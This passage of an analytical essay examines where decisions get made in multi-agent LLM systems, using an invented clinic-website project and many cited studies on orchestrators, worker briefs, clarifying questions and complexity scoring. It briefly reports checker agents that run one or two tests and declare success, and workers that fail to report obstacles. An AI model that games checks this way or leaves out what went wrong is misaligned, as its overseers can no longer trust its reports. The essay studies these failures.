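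Asking the orchestrator about its decisions afterwards is a poor substitute for a record. When Garg asked his to criticise its decision to delegate, it answered that the largest overhead had come from checking on the workers, which had twice pulled a worker's entire transcript into the main session. The transcripts had indeed been pulled in, but Garg had no figures to confirm that this was the largest overhead, and he treats the claim as the orchestrator's account, not a measurement. The same caution applies when an orchestrator explains afterwards why it took "blind" to mean "using a screen reader".

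### Inside a worker

However detailed the brief, a worker still has to make some choices. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) states this as a principle: "Actions carry implicit decisions". Yan works at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, and his post argues from the company's experience and reports no measurements.

His example is a request to build a copy of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which a bird flaps between green pipes. The orchestrator assigns the moving background and pipes to one worker and the bird to another. The first worker misreads its brief and produces scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second produces a bird that doesn't look like part of a game or move like the original. A final agent then has to combine the two.

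Yan thinks giving both workers the original request helps less than one might expect, partly because the request may have come out of a long conversation and partly because the orchestrator may have learned important details while splitting the task. He therefore imagines a second version in which the workers share all the earlier context. Both then have the goal of making Flappy Bird, but the bird and the background may still have completely different visual styles, because neither worker has access to the other's work. Drawing a bird requires choosing a size, an outline and a set of colours. The request didn't specify these, and nothing prompts either worker to report them as decisions.

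Even a brief that looks complete can leave room for interpretation. In 2024, many coding tools had a large model describe an edit in words and a small model rewrite the file to match. According to Yan, the small model often made the wrong edit because of very slight ambiguities in the description. By mid-2025, it was more common for one model to decide on the edit and make it.

A worker's choice is recorded mostly in the product itself. Anyone can see that the bird is blue, but not whether somebody asked for blue, whether the worker also considered yellow, or whether the colour came with the first line of code. The worker's transcript may help, but the orchestrator normally receives only a summary of it. Anthropic's developers had a similar problem when users complained that agents were missing obvious information. Until they added full tracing to the live system, they couldn't tell whether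 the agents were searching badly, choosing poor sources or running into broken tools.

In 2025, Yan advised ruling out by default any design in which agents act without knowing what the others have decided, and usually using a single agent. Anthropic published its favourable account of a multi-agent system the next day. The two positions are closer than they look, because Anthropic's workers search and report rather than write parts of one shared product. Their choices can still conflict, as the semiconductor briefs showed, but the result is wasted effort or a gap in coverage, whereas a conflict between workers writing parts of the same program ends up in the program.

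Cognition later moved some way towards layered systems. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, another company report, says that a manager version of Devin can now split a large task among several others. Managers trained on small delegated tasks wrote overly prescriptive briefs, which backfired when the manager didn't know the codebase well. Managers also wrongly assumed that their workers shared their knowledge, and workers didn't, by default, send back discoveries for the manager to pass on to the others. Yan gives no figures for these problems.

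Making briefs more specific can therefore cause a problem of its own, because a brief can settle a choice that the orchestrator has too little information to settle well. Suppose the clinic's orchestrator tells a worker to rebuild the calendar in a particular file. The worker then opens the code and finds that another company's software overwrites that file every night. The worker now knows more about where the calendar should go than the orchestrator did, but the brief has already specified the file. Briefs work best when they settle choices that depend on seeing the whole job, such as the boundaries between tasks, and leave open those that depend on details only the worker will see. The orchestrator has less need to get this division right in advance if workers can ask questions or receive more background.

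### When an agent combines the results

The agent that combines the results has to reconcile parts that don't match, choose between findings that disagree, and decide when the work is complete. In Anthropic's research system, the lead agent reads the workers' findings and decides whether to commission more research. It therefore has to judge how much research is enough, a success criterion that users seldom state. In the clinic example, brief 37 produces a list of the remaining faults and brief 38 publishes the new version. Before publication, the orchestrator has to decide which of those faults the clinic can accept.

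Some systems leave part of this decision to a separate worker that checks the result. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* advises developers to give such a checker concrete criteria, for example "Run the full test suite and report all failures" instead of "make sure it works". It warns that checkers otherwise tend to run one or two tests, see them pass and declare success. A checker with the vaguer instruction has to decide for itself what "works" means, and may choose the definition that is easiest to satisfy.

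The same guidance describes a loss of information at each handoff, like a game of telephone. An agent that writes tests doesn't know why the agent that wrote the code made its choices. In *Organizations* (1993, first published in 1958), March and Simon call a closely related process in human organisations uncertainty absorption. One person draws conclusions from evidence and passes on only the conclusions, so the doubts behind them disappear. For instance, sales staff who can't decide between forecasts of 3,000 and 7,000 report 5,000, and the factory plans for 5,000 as if it were a fact. People further along have little means of checking the number, so the person who produced it gains a good deal of influence over what the organisation does.

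Brief 34 would have the same effect. Under it, the worker reports whether it reached the confirmation page and, if not, where it got stuck. A worker that succeeded on its third attempt, after fourteen minutes, would report success. The orchestrator would count this as a pass, although a patient in the same position might well have given up. The orchestrator had already limited which problems it could learn about when it chose a report format that doesn't ask for the time taken or the number of attempts.

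AI systems have one advantage over a 1950s office, because a worker's transcript can be stored and read later, while a clerk's doubts might exist only in the clerk's head. But an orchestrator that read every transcript would have the problem Garg describes, in which tens of thousands of tokens of raw output stayed in the main session and took up some of the model's attention at every later step. He sees keeping that material out as the main purpose of using workers. As a compromise, Anthropic suggests that for some kinds of output, workers save their full results as files and send the lead agent only a reference to them. This keeps the evidence available but doesn't guarantee that anyone reads it.

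*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents estimated probabilities. In one case, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones committed to a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. In another case, the agents criticised one another's estimates and a correct minority view disappeared. These single cases show that this can happen among AI agents, but not how often. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) recommends preserving disagreement and checking evidence, with human review where the stakes are high.

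The finished product shows only which finding won. Whatever the combining agent rejected survives in the logs, if the system keeps any.

### In the model's trained habits

Agents sometimes keep making the same choice even though no rule, brief or reasoning accounts for it. Testers of Anthropic's research system noticed that early agents consistently chose content farms (websites that publish low-quality articles written to rank highly in search engines) over more authoritative sources such as academic papers and personal blogs. The model had presumably learned this preference in training, or at least had learned nothing that counteracted the search engine's ranking. The developers then added advice about source quality to the prompts, so that the choice was no longer left open.

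A single run contains almost no sign of a habit like this, because the transcript shows an agent searching, opening a page and quoting it, which looks normal. The pattern appears only when someone compares many runs, or when a person who would have chosen differently reads the results. Agreement between runs isn't much reassurance either, since agents that all filled the gap in the same wrong way would agree just as closely. Pu and colleagues could fairly call a gap benign when the runs agreed because they could also check the answers.

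If every agent in a system runs on the same model, a checker may well share the habit it is supposed to catch. Yan is fairly optimistic about this. When a second agent reviews Devin's code without seeing the first agent's context, it finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, roughly 58% of them severe. The company found that review worked best this way. But the model can recognise a bug as wrong once it looks. A preference for certain sources, or for a certain idea of who counts as blind, may not look wrong to any copy of the model, so the review figures give little evidence about whether a second agent would catch it.

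The company that trained the model is in some sense responsible for how it habitually fills gaps in a request, but in many cases nobody there intended the habit or knew about it. Asking who decided is therefore not very useful.

### A simple count for the clinic

An example with invented numbers roughly illustrates how the decisions might be divided. Suppose the manager's request leaves 12 independent choices open, each with four options. There are then 4¹² = 16,777,216 possible results. If the options are equally likely, each choice takes 2 bits of information to specify, so picking one result takes 12 × 2 = 24 bits.

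| Where the choice is settled | Choices | Number | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator's split | Which patients count as blind; what counts as usable; which parts of the service to include; which browsers and screen readers to test; whether to repair or rebuild the calendar; how much to spend; whether to involve real patients | 7 | 14 |
| Inside workers | How to word the image descriptions; how the calendar reads out a date; when an error message is read out; how detailed to make the guide for reception staff | 4 | 8 |
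| Combining the results | Which remaining faults to accept | 1 | 2 |
| Total | | 12 | 24 |

The orchestrator's seven choices reduce the 16,777,216 possible results to 1,024. The workers' four choices reduce these to 4, and the last choice, made when the results are combined, leaves one. If the orchestrator also combines the results, as it usually does, it settles 16 of the 24 bits. The manager, who made the request, settles none. These figures hold only if no standard or standing instruction applied. If the clinic's accessibility standard had already fixed two of the choices, 4 of the bits would have been settled before the run.

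The count's most obvious weakness is that it treats every choice as equally important. Deciding that patients with some sight don't count as blind takes 2 bits, and so does deciding how the calendar reads out a date, but the first decision could leave many of the patients with a website they still can't use.

Real choices are also rarely independent. Once the orchestrator has restricted the work to screen-reader users, most of the options for text size and colour no longer matter. If one 2-bit choice completely determines another, the two together take 2 bits, not 4. The bits for a pair of choices are H(X) + H(Y | X), where H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains about Y once X is known. Dependence makes the total smaller and increases the share of whichever agent decides first, so early decisions have more influence than the table shows, as with Simon's facade and floor plan.

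The 24 bits measure how much the request leaves open, but a model's trained habits can make the system much more predictable than that number suggests. Suppose a model picks the same option 97% of the time and each of the other three 1% of the time. The entropy of that choice is about 0.24 bits, and the total for twelve such choices is about 2.9 bits. Someone who knew the model well could predict most of the result before the run started, but the request would be just as vague, and the manager would still have made none of the choices.

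The list of twelve choices is also not definitive. Simon's architect discovers many of the requirements only while working, and two careful people who went through the clinic's request would probably write different lists.

### How many failures come from specification?

A good estimate of how often open choices cause failures would help in deciding which of these places matters most. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to providing one. It introduces MAST, a classification of 14 kinds of failure in three groups, and its latest version applies MAST to 1,642 records of runs from seven multi-agent frameworks. A language model did most of the labelling.

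The largest group accounts for 44.2% of the failures. The latest version of the study calls this group "system design issues", which fits its contents better than the name used in earlier versions, "specification issues". Other work, such as *LumiMAS* (2025), a system for monitoring multi-agent systems, repeats the earlier name, which can lead readers to think that bad specifications cause nearly half of all failures.

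| Failure in the "system design" group | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| Repeating steps that are already done | 15.7% |
| Not knowing when to stop | 12.4% |
| Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| Losing the history of the conversation | 2.8% |
| Disobeying the agent's assigned role | 1.5% |

Only the two kinds of disobedience, 13.3% together, have "specification" in their names, and they describe agents that broke an instruction they had received, which is nearly the opposite of receiving an incomplete one. Not knowing when to stop, at 12.4%, is closer to a missing success criterion. The second group, which covers misalignment between agents, also includes a failure that involves an open choice. In 6.8% of cases, an agent acted on a wrong assumption instead of asking for clarification. Together, these two failures make up 19.2%, but that is a loose estimate of how often open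 choices cause problems. Some agents may fail to stop even though the stopping condition was clear, and a badly settled choice can also be recorded under another label, such as an incorrect check at the end.

Clearer wording from the user doesn't prevent every failure. Cemri and colleagues describe a request for a version of Wordle, the puzzle with a new five-letter word each day. The system built a game with a fixed list of words, and did so again after the request became more explicit. Giving a system's agents clearer roles raised task success by 9.4%, and adding a check of the finished work against the top-level objective raised it by 15.6%. Designers control both the agents' instructions and the final check, so it seems they could fix much of the trouble with unspecified choices without asking users to write better requests.

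*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches MAST's three groups to three places in a system: the specifications for each agent's task and role, the handoffs between agents, and the criteria for judging the joint output complete. These correspond roughly to the split, the exchange of results and the combining step. None of the three groups covers trained habits, and a classification of failed runs could hardly include them. If every agent prefers the same poor sources, or takes "blind" to mean the same thing, the run may produce a finished answer with no visible error in its record for a labeller to mark.

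## Should workers ask, be told more, or decide for themselves?

Suppose that in brief 22 of the clinic example, the orchestrator tells a worker to describe each image on a page in one sentence but doesn't explain what the descriptions are for. One image is a photograph of the clinic's front door, with two steps and a ramp at the side. The worker could ask the orchestrator, or even the manager, whether to mention the steps. The orchestrator could have prevented the question by writing in the brief that blind patients will rely on the descriptions when they visit. Or the worker could write "The entrance to the clinic" and note in its report that it left out the steps and the ramp.

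Asking takes time and requires somebody who can answer, and agents often ask about the wrong things or fail to notice that information is missing. A worker that is told the whole purpose has more to read and may go beyond its own part of the job. A worker that decides for itself loses no time, but a wrong choice can reach the finished product if nobody reads the note explaining it. Researchers have tested asking much more thoroughly than the other two options, mostly with coding agents.

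### Coding agents that can ask a user

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, started from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects that human annotators had judged clear enough to solve. They had GPT-4o shorten each report, keeping its technical terms but dropping most of the detail. They then tested six models under three conditions. The agent received the original report in the "full" condition and only the short version in the "hidden" condition. In the "interaction" condition, it received the short version and had to question a simulated user, another copy of GPT-4o that had the original report, knew which files needed changing, and said so when it didn't have an answer.

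Every model solved significantly more problems when it could ask questions, up to 74% more, but none solved as many as it did with the full reports. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-report total by asking questions, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. Without answers, Claude Sonnet 4 made up for the missing detail by exploring more of the code and trying several solutions, which was so expensive that the researchers ran it on only 100 of the 500 problems in the hidden condition.

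The set-up probably overstates the benefit of asking. The simulated user always replied, and the shortened reports contained fewer error messages and code snippets than the vague reports that real people write, so there was more to gain from a question. An answer helps only if the agent uses it, and Qwen 3 Coder often searched the code for the files to change even after the user had named them.

The prompt in these runs required questions because the models otherwise almost never asked any. A separate experiment tested whether agents could tell when they needed to ask. Each agent received either a full report or a shortened one, and the prompt either permitted questions or encouraged them to varying degrees. An ideal agent would ask about every shortened report and none of the full ones.

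| Model | Asked needlessly (questions permitted) | Failed to ask (questions permitted) | Asked needlessly (strongly encouraged) | Failed to ask (strongly encouraged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 44% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 81% | 36% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% | 97% | 6% | 66% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 30% | 31% | 4% | 94% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
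| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 93% | 6% |

Encouraging the models to ask questions made Claude Sonnet 4 better at telling the two kinds of report apart, but it mostly made Llama ask about everything and made Deepseek-v2 ask less. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones might do better, but the results suggest that adding "ask if anything is unclear" to the brief is an unreliable fix.

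The models also differed in what they asked. The two Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and then asked about four questions on average, mostly about how the software should behave. Deepseek-v2 asked immediately, often about implementation details that a user wouldn't know. A worker should explore first, as the Sonnet models did, and ask only what the orchestrator or the user alone can answer.

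Picking good questions is still hard. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a filter that drafts questions, drops those that the requirements already answer, and generates programs under different answers to the rest. A question is worth asking if the programs behave differently. The filter scored 19.86% on F1, which combines the share of an agent's questions that were necessary with the share of necessary questions that it asked. Claude Code scored 9.63% and OpenHands, another coding agent, scored 10.61%. The filter's score was about twice as high, but it still asked many needless questions, missed many necessary ones, or both.

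Scale AI found a much larger shortfall than Vijayvargiya and colleagues did for the best models. In its tests, agents with full information solved 80% to 90% of problems within three attempts, while agents with partial information and a tool for asking a human solved only about 30%. The company calls the missing skill selective escalation, which means recognising that necessary information is unavailable and asking a person before continuing. The studies used different tasks, so the gap between their results could come from the tasks as much as from the agents.

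### One agent finds the gap and another writes the code

Using separate agents to detect missing information and to write the code seems to help. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) tested this, also on an underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the multi-agent system solved 69.4% of the problems, against 61.2% for a single agent, and came close to agents that had the full reports. It asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones.

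One plausible reason is that developers train coding agents to finish tasks on their own, whereas an agent whose only job is to look for gaps has no code to write. But a system with more agents probably does more work on each problem, so the extra 8.2 points may not all come from the separation.

*Eliciting Specifications* (2026) describes a stricter separation. One agent reads a description of a programming task, asks a simulated developer at most 3 or 10 questions, and writes a fuller description. A separate model turns this into a formal specification in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. A missing detail reaches that model only if the first agent asks about it, the developer answers, and the agent includes the answer in its description. An orchestrator that questions a user before writing its briefs can lose details at the same three points.

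*SWE-Clar* (2026) proposes a way to tell these losses apart from bad programming. A coding agent questions a "client" agent that has the complete requirements, and a supervisor agent checks each reply before it goes out. During this phase, the coding agent can inspect the files but can't start building. It receives separate scores for what it learned about the requirements and whether its software passes the tests. Comparing the scores can help distinguish an agent that never asked about the requirements from one that learned them all and still built the wrong thing.

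In a layered system, it usually makes sense to ask the user before splitting the objective, because one answer can then shape every brief. If the clinic's orchestrator asks the manager whether "blind" includes patients with some sight, the answer affects dozens of tasks. The worker with brief 14 might think of the same question, but by then the objective has been split without a task for larger text. But other gaps appear only once a worker opens the code. *MAC* (2025), a framework for customer-service systems with several agents, treats whether the supervisor or the specialist should ask the user as a case-by-case decision.

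### Questions from a worker to its orchestrator

The experiments described so far test questions that an agent asks a user, or a model playing one. In *AgentAsk*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested questions between agents. They examined 824 logs of multi-agent runs message by message and sorted the errors they found at handoffs. Of these errors, 36.8% were wrong facts or malformed data that later agents accepted, 29.1% were missing details, 27.3% were names or references that agents understood differently, and 6.8% were tasks sent to an agent without the right skill.

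They then trained a small model to read each message between agents and decide whether to let it through or first send one of the agents a short question. This raised average accuracy by 3.29 to 3.45 points in four multi-agent frameworks, over five benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and coding. GPT-5 in the same role added 4.40 to 4.69 points but was slower and more expensive. On one mathematics benchmark, GPT-5 increased running time by 29% and cost by 34%, compared with 8% and 4.9% for the small model.

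The questions came from this extra model, not the worker that had to do the task. The benchmark tasks also have definite right answers, so the gains mostly come from repairing information that the system already had but had garbled. They are weak evidence about how to fill in details that a vague request left out.

In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a worker can pause at any point and ask the orchestrator for a change, reporting its progress and giving evidence for the request. The orchestrator can revise the task, add context, tools or time, or stop the worker. A worker that continues keeps its memory of the work so far. In Ruan and colleagues' system, by contrast, the orchestrator changes course only after a worker has finished.

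Feng and colleagues give a simple argument for having workers report before they finish. Suppose a worker runs for H steps, a problem is equally likely to arise at any step, and the orchestrator must step in within δ steps to repair it. If the orchestrator gets no report until the worker finishes, it can step in soon enough only when the problem arises in the last δ steps, which has probability δ/H. With a 40-step run and a 4-step window, that is 10%.

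They tested the system on GAIA2, a benchmark in which circumstances change during the task (an email reply might alter the goal, for example). With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the worker, it solved 55.5% of tasks, against 44.5% for the best rival, a single agent, and 43.0% for Ruan and colleagues' system. On SWE-bench Verified, where nothing changes midway, it led the best rival by only 79% to 78%. Letting workers decide when to pause worked better overall than having the orchestrator check in every few steps, because frequent checks interrupted their work.

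The workers' requests also helped improve later briefs. Feng and colleagues used a model to judge whether each request resulted from a mistake in the orchestrator's earlier decisions, and trained a small orchestrator on those judgements as well as on final results. This orchestrator solved 49.2% of GAIA2 tasks, compared with 46.1% after training on final results alone.

This is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing questions between worker and orchestrator, but it doesn't isolate questions about unclear briefs. A worker can also ask for a missing tool or a bigger budget, and the overall scores combine all of these requests. In the most controlled test, the researchers withdrew tools at random during a run, and the system recovered in 92% of cases, with an average delay of 1.67 steps. A similar test for briefs would delete a detail that the orchestrator knows, then compare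 workers that can ask for it with workers that can't.

Even with a perfect result on that test, the clinic's orchestrator may know no more than its workers about what the manager wants. If a worker asks whether to mention the steps and the orchestrator answers with a guess, the orchestrator has made the decision instead of the worker, and the manager still has not been asked.

Asking upward also requires the worker to recognise when it needs help, which is hardest for the cheap models that often do routine work. Yan describes an experiment at Cognition in which a fast, cheaper model, SWE-1.5, could consult a stronger one. This did not work well because SWE-1.5 was too weak to judge when to ask and what to ask about. Consultation worked better between leading models of similar strength. Cognition found it best to send the stronger model a copy of the asker's whole context with a broad question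 such as "what should I do?", since a narrow question could leave out what the asker had overlooked.

Workers also fail to report obvious obstacles. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes a worker that had to find GDP growth figures on the World Bank's website but couldn't open the page because of the site's rules on automated visitors. The worker didn't report this, so the orchestrator sent out the same request again, which failed for the same reason. In another case, a worker correctly dated the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* to 2016, but the orchestrator dated it to 2022 in its reasoning and concluded that the worker was wrong. Letting workers ask questions and report problems is of limited use if the orchestrator doesn't believe them.

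### Instructions that nobody questions

Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from organisation theory for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without scrutiny. In current AI systems, safety training and system instructions set the limits of this zone, and a model complies with anything that doesn't clearly violate them. When one person instructs one agent, that person can at least check the result and object. Tomašev and colleagues worry about chains in which A instructs B and B instructs C. Each agent may alter the request slightly, with no single change bad enough for the next agent to refuse.

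In the clinic example, the orchestrator might turn the manager's "usable by blind patients" into "works with a screen reader", and a lower orchestrator might turn that into "every field has a label". A worker then labels the date-of-birth field "dob_2", its name in the database. Each step is a fair reading of the one before, but a blind patient using the form hears "dob 2" instead of "date of birth".

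A requirement is more likely to be lost in a longer chain of handoffs. If each handoff preserves it with probability p, independently of the others, and nobody restores what is lost, it survives n handoffs with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.95, a value chosen only for illustration, that is 86% for three handoffs and 60% for ten. Most current systems have only two or three levels, so the problem would be much worse in the long chains between independent agents that Tomašev and colleagues expect to develop.

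Their remedy is "dynamic cognitive friction", which means an agent should recognise when a request is permitted but so ambiguous in context that the agent should challenge the sender or ask a human to confirm. They also warn about the "authority gradient", an idea from aviation. A large gap in ability or status can stop a junior crew member from speaking up and lead the senior one to overestimate what the junior knows. In AI systems, a strong orchestrator may give too little detail in its instructions, and a worker trained to be agreeable may not object.

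Tomašev and colleagues propose this design but don't test it in an experiment. The threshold is hard to set. With too little friction, workers behave like Qwen 3 Coder, which never asked, and with too much they behave like Llama, which asked about nearly everything.

A worker that might challenge a brief also needs to know whose instructions count. Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026) gives the most trust to Anthropic, then generally to operators (the businesses that build products on Claude), then to users. It assigns the operator and user roles by position in the conversation, so another AI agent can fill them. An orchestrator is therefore an operator or user to its workers, while what they send back counts as information, not instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, similarly ranks OpenAI's rules first, then developers' instructions,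 then users'. By default, it gives no authority to instructions in tool output.

Under both documents, a worker should normally follow its brief, and a brief can't authorise what the company's rules forbid. But neither document's ranking of instructions protects the user's original wishes if the brief misstates them, because a worker that has only the brief has nothing to compare it with.

Software settings can matter as much as these principles. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), some permission settings in the main session override a worker's own, including the usual starting setting for interactive sessions. Cautious permissions that a developer gives a worker may therefore have no effect. The handbook also advises that every brief state when the worker should stop and report uncertainty, which at least gives the worker explicit permission to object.

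### Telling workers more, or nothing at all

Yan generally advises sharing as much context as possible between agents, including plans and to-do lists. The brief matters because it is often the only context a worker has. *SearchSwarm* (2026), which describes a system for long research tasks, calls it "the sole channel through which a subagent receives context". Claude Code lets users choose between an ordinary worker, which starts without the earlier conversation, and a "fork", which inherits all of it.

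A middle option is for the orchestrator to choose which background to share. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system in which workers write machine-checkable proofs without access to the orchestrator's conversation, but the orchestrator can attach files to a brief. These may include a style guide, notes from an earlier worker, or a list of statements already known to be false, with counterexamples. The list is especially useful because a worker wouldn't know to ask for it. Ruan and colleagues' small comparison also favoured selected context.

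Sharing more context has drawbacks beyond the extra tokens. Long contexts make models less reliable, and Tomašev and colleagues point out that context-heavy tasks expose more sensitive information and are harder to give to less trusted agents. Most of these problems come from sharing a project's history, but its purpose is usually much shorter. Adding "blind patients will rely on these descriptions when they visit" to brief 22 would take about ten words and would probably lead the worker to mention the steps and the ramp. It would also give the worker a reason to rewrite other parts of the page, so the brief would still need a boundary such as "change nothing else".

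The best-known counterexample comes from Yan's own company, Cognition, whose code reviewer worked best with none of the coding agent's context. Yan says the reviewer has to reason backwards from the code, so it can question things the coding agent accepted, such as a user's request for an insecure design. Yan adds that the coding agent may have filled its context with files, commands and failed attempts over hours of work, while the reviewer reads only the change and looks up what it needs.

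*Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026) makes a related case for keeping the agent that writes a fix independent of the agent that validates it. It also warns that an orchestrator can undo this independence because it collects summaries from all its workers. An error in one summary can affect every later decision the orchestrator makes, including what it tells the validator.

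Writing and reviewing differ mainly in what happens when two agents disagree. When two workers write parts of one product, as with the Flappy Bird copy, their disagreement ends up in the product, so they benefit from shared assumptions. A reviewer is valuable partly because it doesn't share the coder's assumptions, and a disagreement between them may reveal a mistake.

But a reviewer that doesn't know the purpose can check only whether the code works, not whether it is what somebody wanted. It might find a broken button on the clinic's form but would have no reason to notice that the text is too small for patients with poor sight. Cognition partly handles this by sending the reviewer's findings back to the coding agent, which has the user's instructions and filters out anything that contradicts them or is out of scope. However, this can't recover problems the reviewer missed. A reviewer may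 therefore do better with the purpose and the success criteria but not the coder's reasoning, though this is a guess because Cognition hasn't published figures for a reviewer with either kind of context.

### Choosing and leaving a record

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' responses to vague questions into three groups: asking a clarifying question, stating an assumption and proceeding, and showing no sign of noticing that anything is missing. When an agent states its assumption, the user can object to it. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies a stricter standard. It counts a response as clarification only if the agent stops the task and identifies the problem, so an agent that stated a sensible assumption and carried on would fail.

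The appropriate standard depends on what the agent is doing. The stricter test includes transaction requests that don't specify whether to buy or sell, and buying shares instead of selling them is hard to undo. A research report that opens with the wrong assumption wastes a few minutes of the reader's time. Tomašev and colleagues similarly distinguish drafting an email, which is reversible, from sending it.

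As a rough rule, a worker should ask when q × L > c, where q is the probability that its own choice would be wrong, L is the time lost if it is wrong, and c is the time taken by asking. If the worker with brief 22 has a 30% chance of describing an image badly, correcting the description later takes 5 minutes, and interrupting the manager takes 3 minutes, the expected loss is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 minutes, so the worker should choose and record its choice. For brief 38, which publishes the new website, even a 10% chance of a fault that takes 10 hours to fix gives an expected loss of an hour, so the system should ask. Recording a choice lowers L because somebody can find a mistake sooner. The rule depends on the agent's estimate of q, though, and an agent that doesn't notice a gap in its brief in effect sets q to zero.

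Workers seem least likely to notice gaps in constraints. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compares what coding agents work out before coding with a checked list of what they need to know. Claude Code covered 79.7% of the points about where to make a change, 64.5% of those about how to make it, and 41.6% of those about constraints and checks. Codex and OpenCode scored lower but followed the same pattern. A worker's list of its own choices will probably also be least complete on constraints, and in Huang and colleagues' experiment these gaps were the hardest to detect from the finished work.

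A brief can require such a list in the report. But if each of the clinic's forty workers listed three choices, somebody would have 120 to read. The manager would probably want to see five or six, and the orchestrator would decide which.

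## Does scoring the agents one by one understate the system's goal?

According to the understatement claim, an assessor who reads the clinic's forty briefs one at a time will score the system's goal too low. Each brief looks like a simple, precise task. Brief 14 covers nine labels and brief 34 covers one test booking, and neither mentions blind patients. No brief contains the plan that divided the objective (the task tree), the dependencies between the parts (the rule that fixing waits for fault-finding), or the test of the combined result (the decision that the remaining faults are few enough to publish the site).

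The strength of the claim depends on how the assessor uses the forty scores. The highest score alone will almost always understate the system's goal, because the whole job contains that agent's brief and thirty-nine others. Whether the sum of the scores also understates it is less obvious and depends on the measure.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) recommends certificates that show how independently an agent acts, from L1, where the user directs the work, to L5, where the user only observes. Developers could also use the certificates to choose agents for a multi-agent system. A system of only L1 agents would stall while every agent waited for instructions, and a system of only L5 agents might be hard to steer or audit. Individual scores are therefore useful for predicting how well agents will work together, but they don't measure the complexity of the agents' joint goal.

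The table scores the clinic example on four measures. The numbers are invented, and the choices left open come from the earlier count of twelve decisions.

| Measure | Largest single brief | All 40 briefs added up | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human effort | 30 minutes | 20 hours | 30 hours |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale | GC.1 or GC.2 | Levels can't be added | GC.4 |
| Description length of the resolved goal | 1,000 bits | 40,000 bits | 27,400 bits |
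| Choices left open | 2 bits | 8 bits | 24 bits |

### Human effort

Suppose an experienced web developer would need 30 minutes for each of the forty briefs, or 20 hours in total. Somebody would also have to interpret the request, split it, write the briefs, resolve conflicting fixes and judge the finished site. If that takes another 10 hours, the whole job takes 30. Each brief is then 1/60 of the job, and all forty together are two thirds of it, because no worker's brief covers the other 10 hours of work.

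The 10 hours are a guess, and the missing share depends on them. The briefs would add up to 91% of the job with 2 hours of planning and integration, and to half of it with 20 hours. The largest brief can't exceed 1/40 of the whole in any of these cases.

That fraction, and therefore the largest brief's score, also depends heavily on how finely the designers told the orchestrator to split the work. Suppose the orchestrator halves every brief, giving 80 briefs of 15 minutes, and the extra coordination brings planning and integration to 12 hours. The largest brief falls from 1/60 of the whole to 1/128, although the patients need the same website.

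Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* that human time also mixes up a task's difficulty with the ability of whoever performs it. They count steps instead. They take records of agents' runs and group low-level actions, such as mouse clicks, into steps that each have a purpose, then group those into larger steps, and so on. A task's complexity is the number of steps it contains at the finest level. To check this measure, they asked a language model to compare tasks at neighbouring levels of complexity, and it judged the higher-level task more complex in 82.6% of comparisons.

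Their measure puts parts and wholes on one scale, as the clinic's assessor needs. But because it counts steps, the whole has exactly as many as its parts combined, provided that no step belongs to two parts. If each brief took five steps, the clinic's forty briefs would total 200. The largest brief would be 1/40 of that total, and the sum would miss only any separate planning or integration steps.

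Wang and colleagues are aware of this limit. They use Wood's 1986 distinction between component complexity (how many steps a task has), coordinative complexity (how much its elements depend on one another) and dynamic complexity (how much the situation changes or remains uncertain). Their step count mainly covers component complexity, because they found the other two hard to estimate reliably from benchmark task descriptions. The claim that scoring agents one by one understates the system's goal is mostly about coordinative complexity, which the count largely leaves out.

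Wang and colleagues' advice to users shows how splitting a task can take a system above the autonomy level of every agent in it. They define an agent's autonomy level as the most complex class of tasks that it completes at or above a chosen success rate. In their example, a user wants an agent to "implement a reinforcement algorithm" with a success rate of, say, 80%, but the agent succeeds less often than that on tasks this complex. Their system therefore recommends splitting the task into simpler ones, such as "implement rollout loop" (one part of the algorithm), and assigning those. They don't test whether agents given the simpler tasks complete the original one.

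Scoring the agents one by one might not understate the system's goal because, as Shavit and colleagues point out, rare failures add up over a long sequence of actions. They describe a developer who used GPT-4 to build a troubleshooting agent for Amazon's cloud services and wrote separate tests for gathering information, calculating and reasoning. Passing all three tests wouldn't show that the agent could chain these abilities together. They see few better options than testing the whole agent in conditions close to real use.

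If each of the clinic's forty briefs succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, and nobody repairs the failures, all forty succeed about 67% of the time (0.99⁴⁰). For the whole job to succeed 95% of the time, each brief would have to succeed about 99.87% of the time. Shavit and colleagues count required reliability as part of a goal's complexity, so each worker's goal is more demanding than its brief suggests. An assessor who tests the workers one by one could therefore underrate the goal's complexity and overrate the system's chance of achieving it.

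### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale

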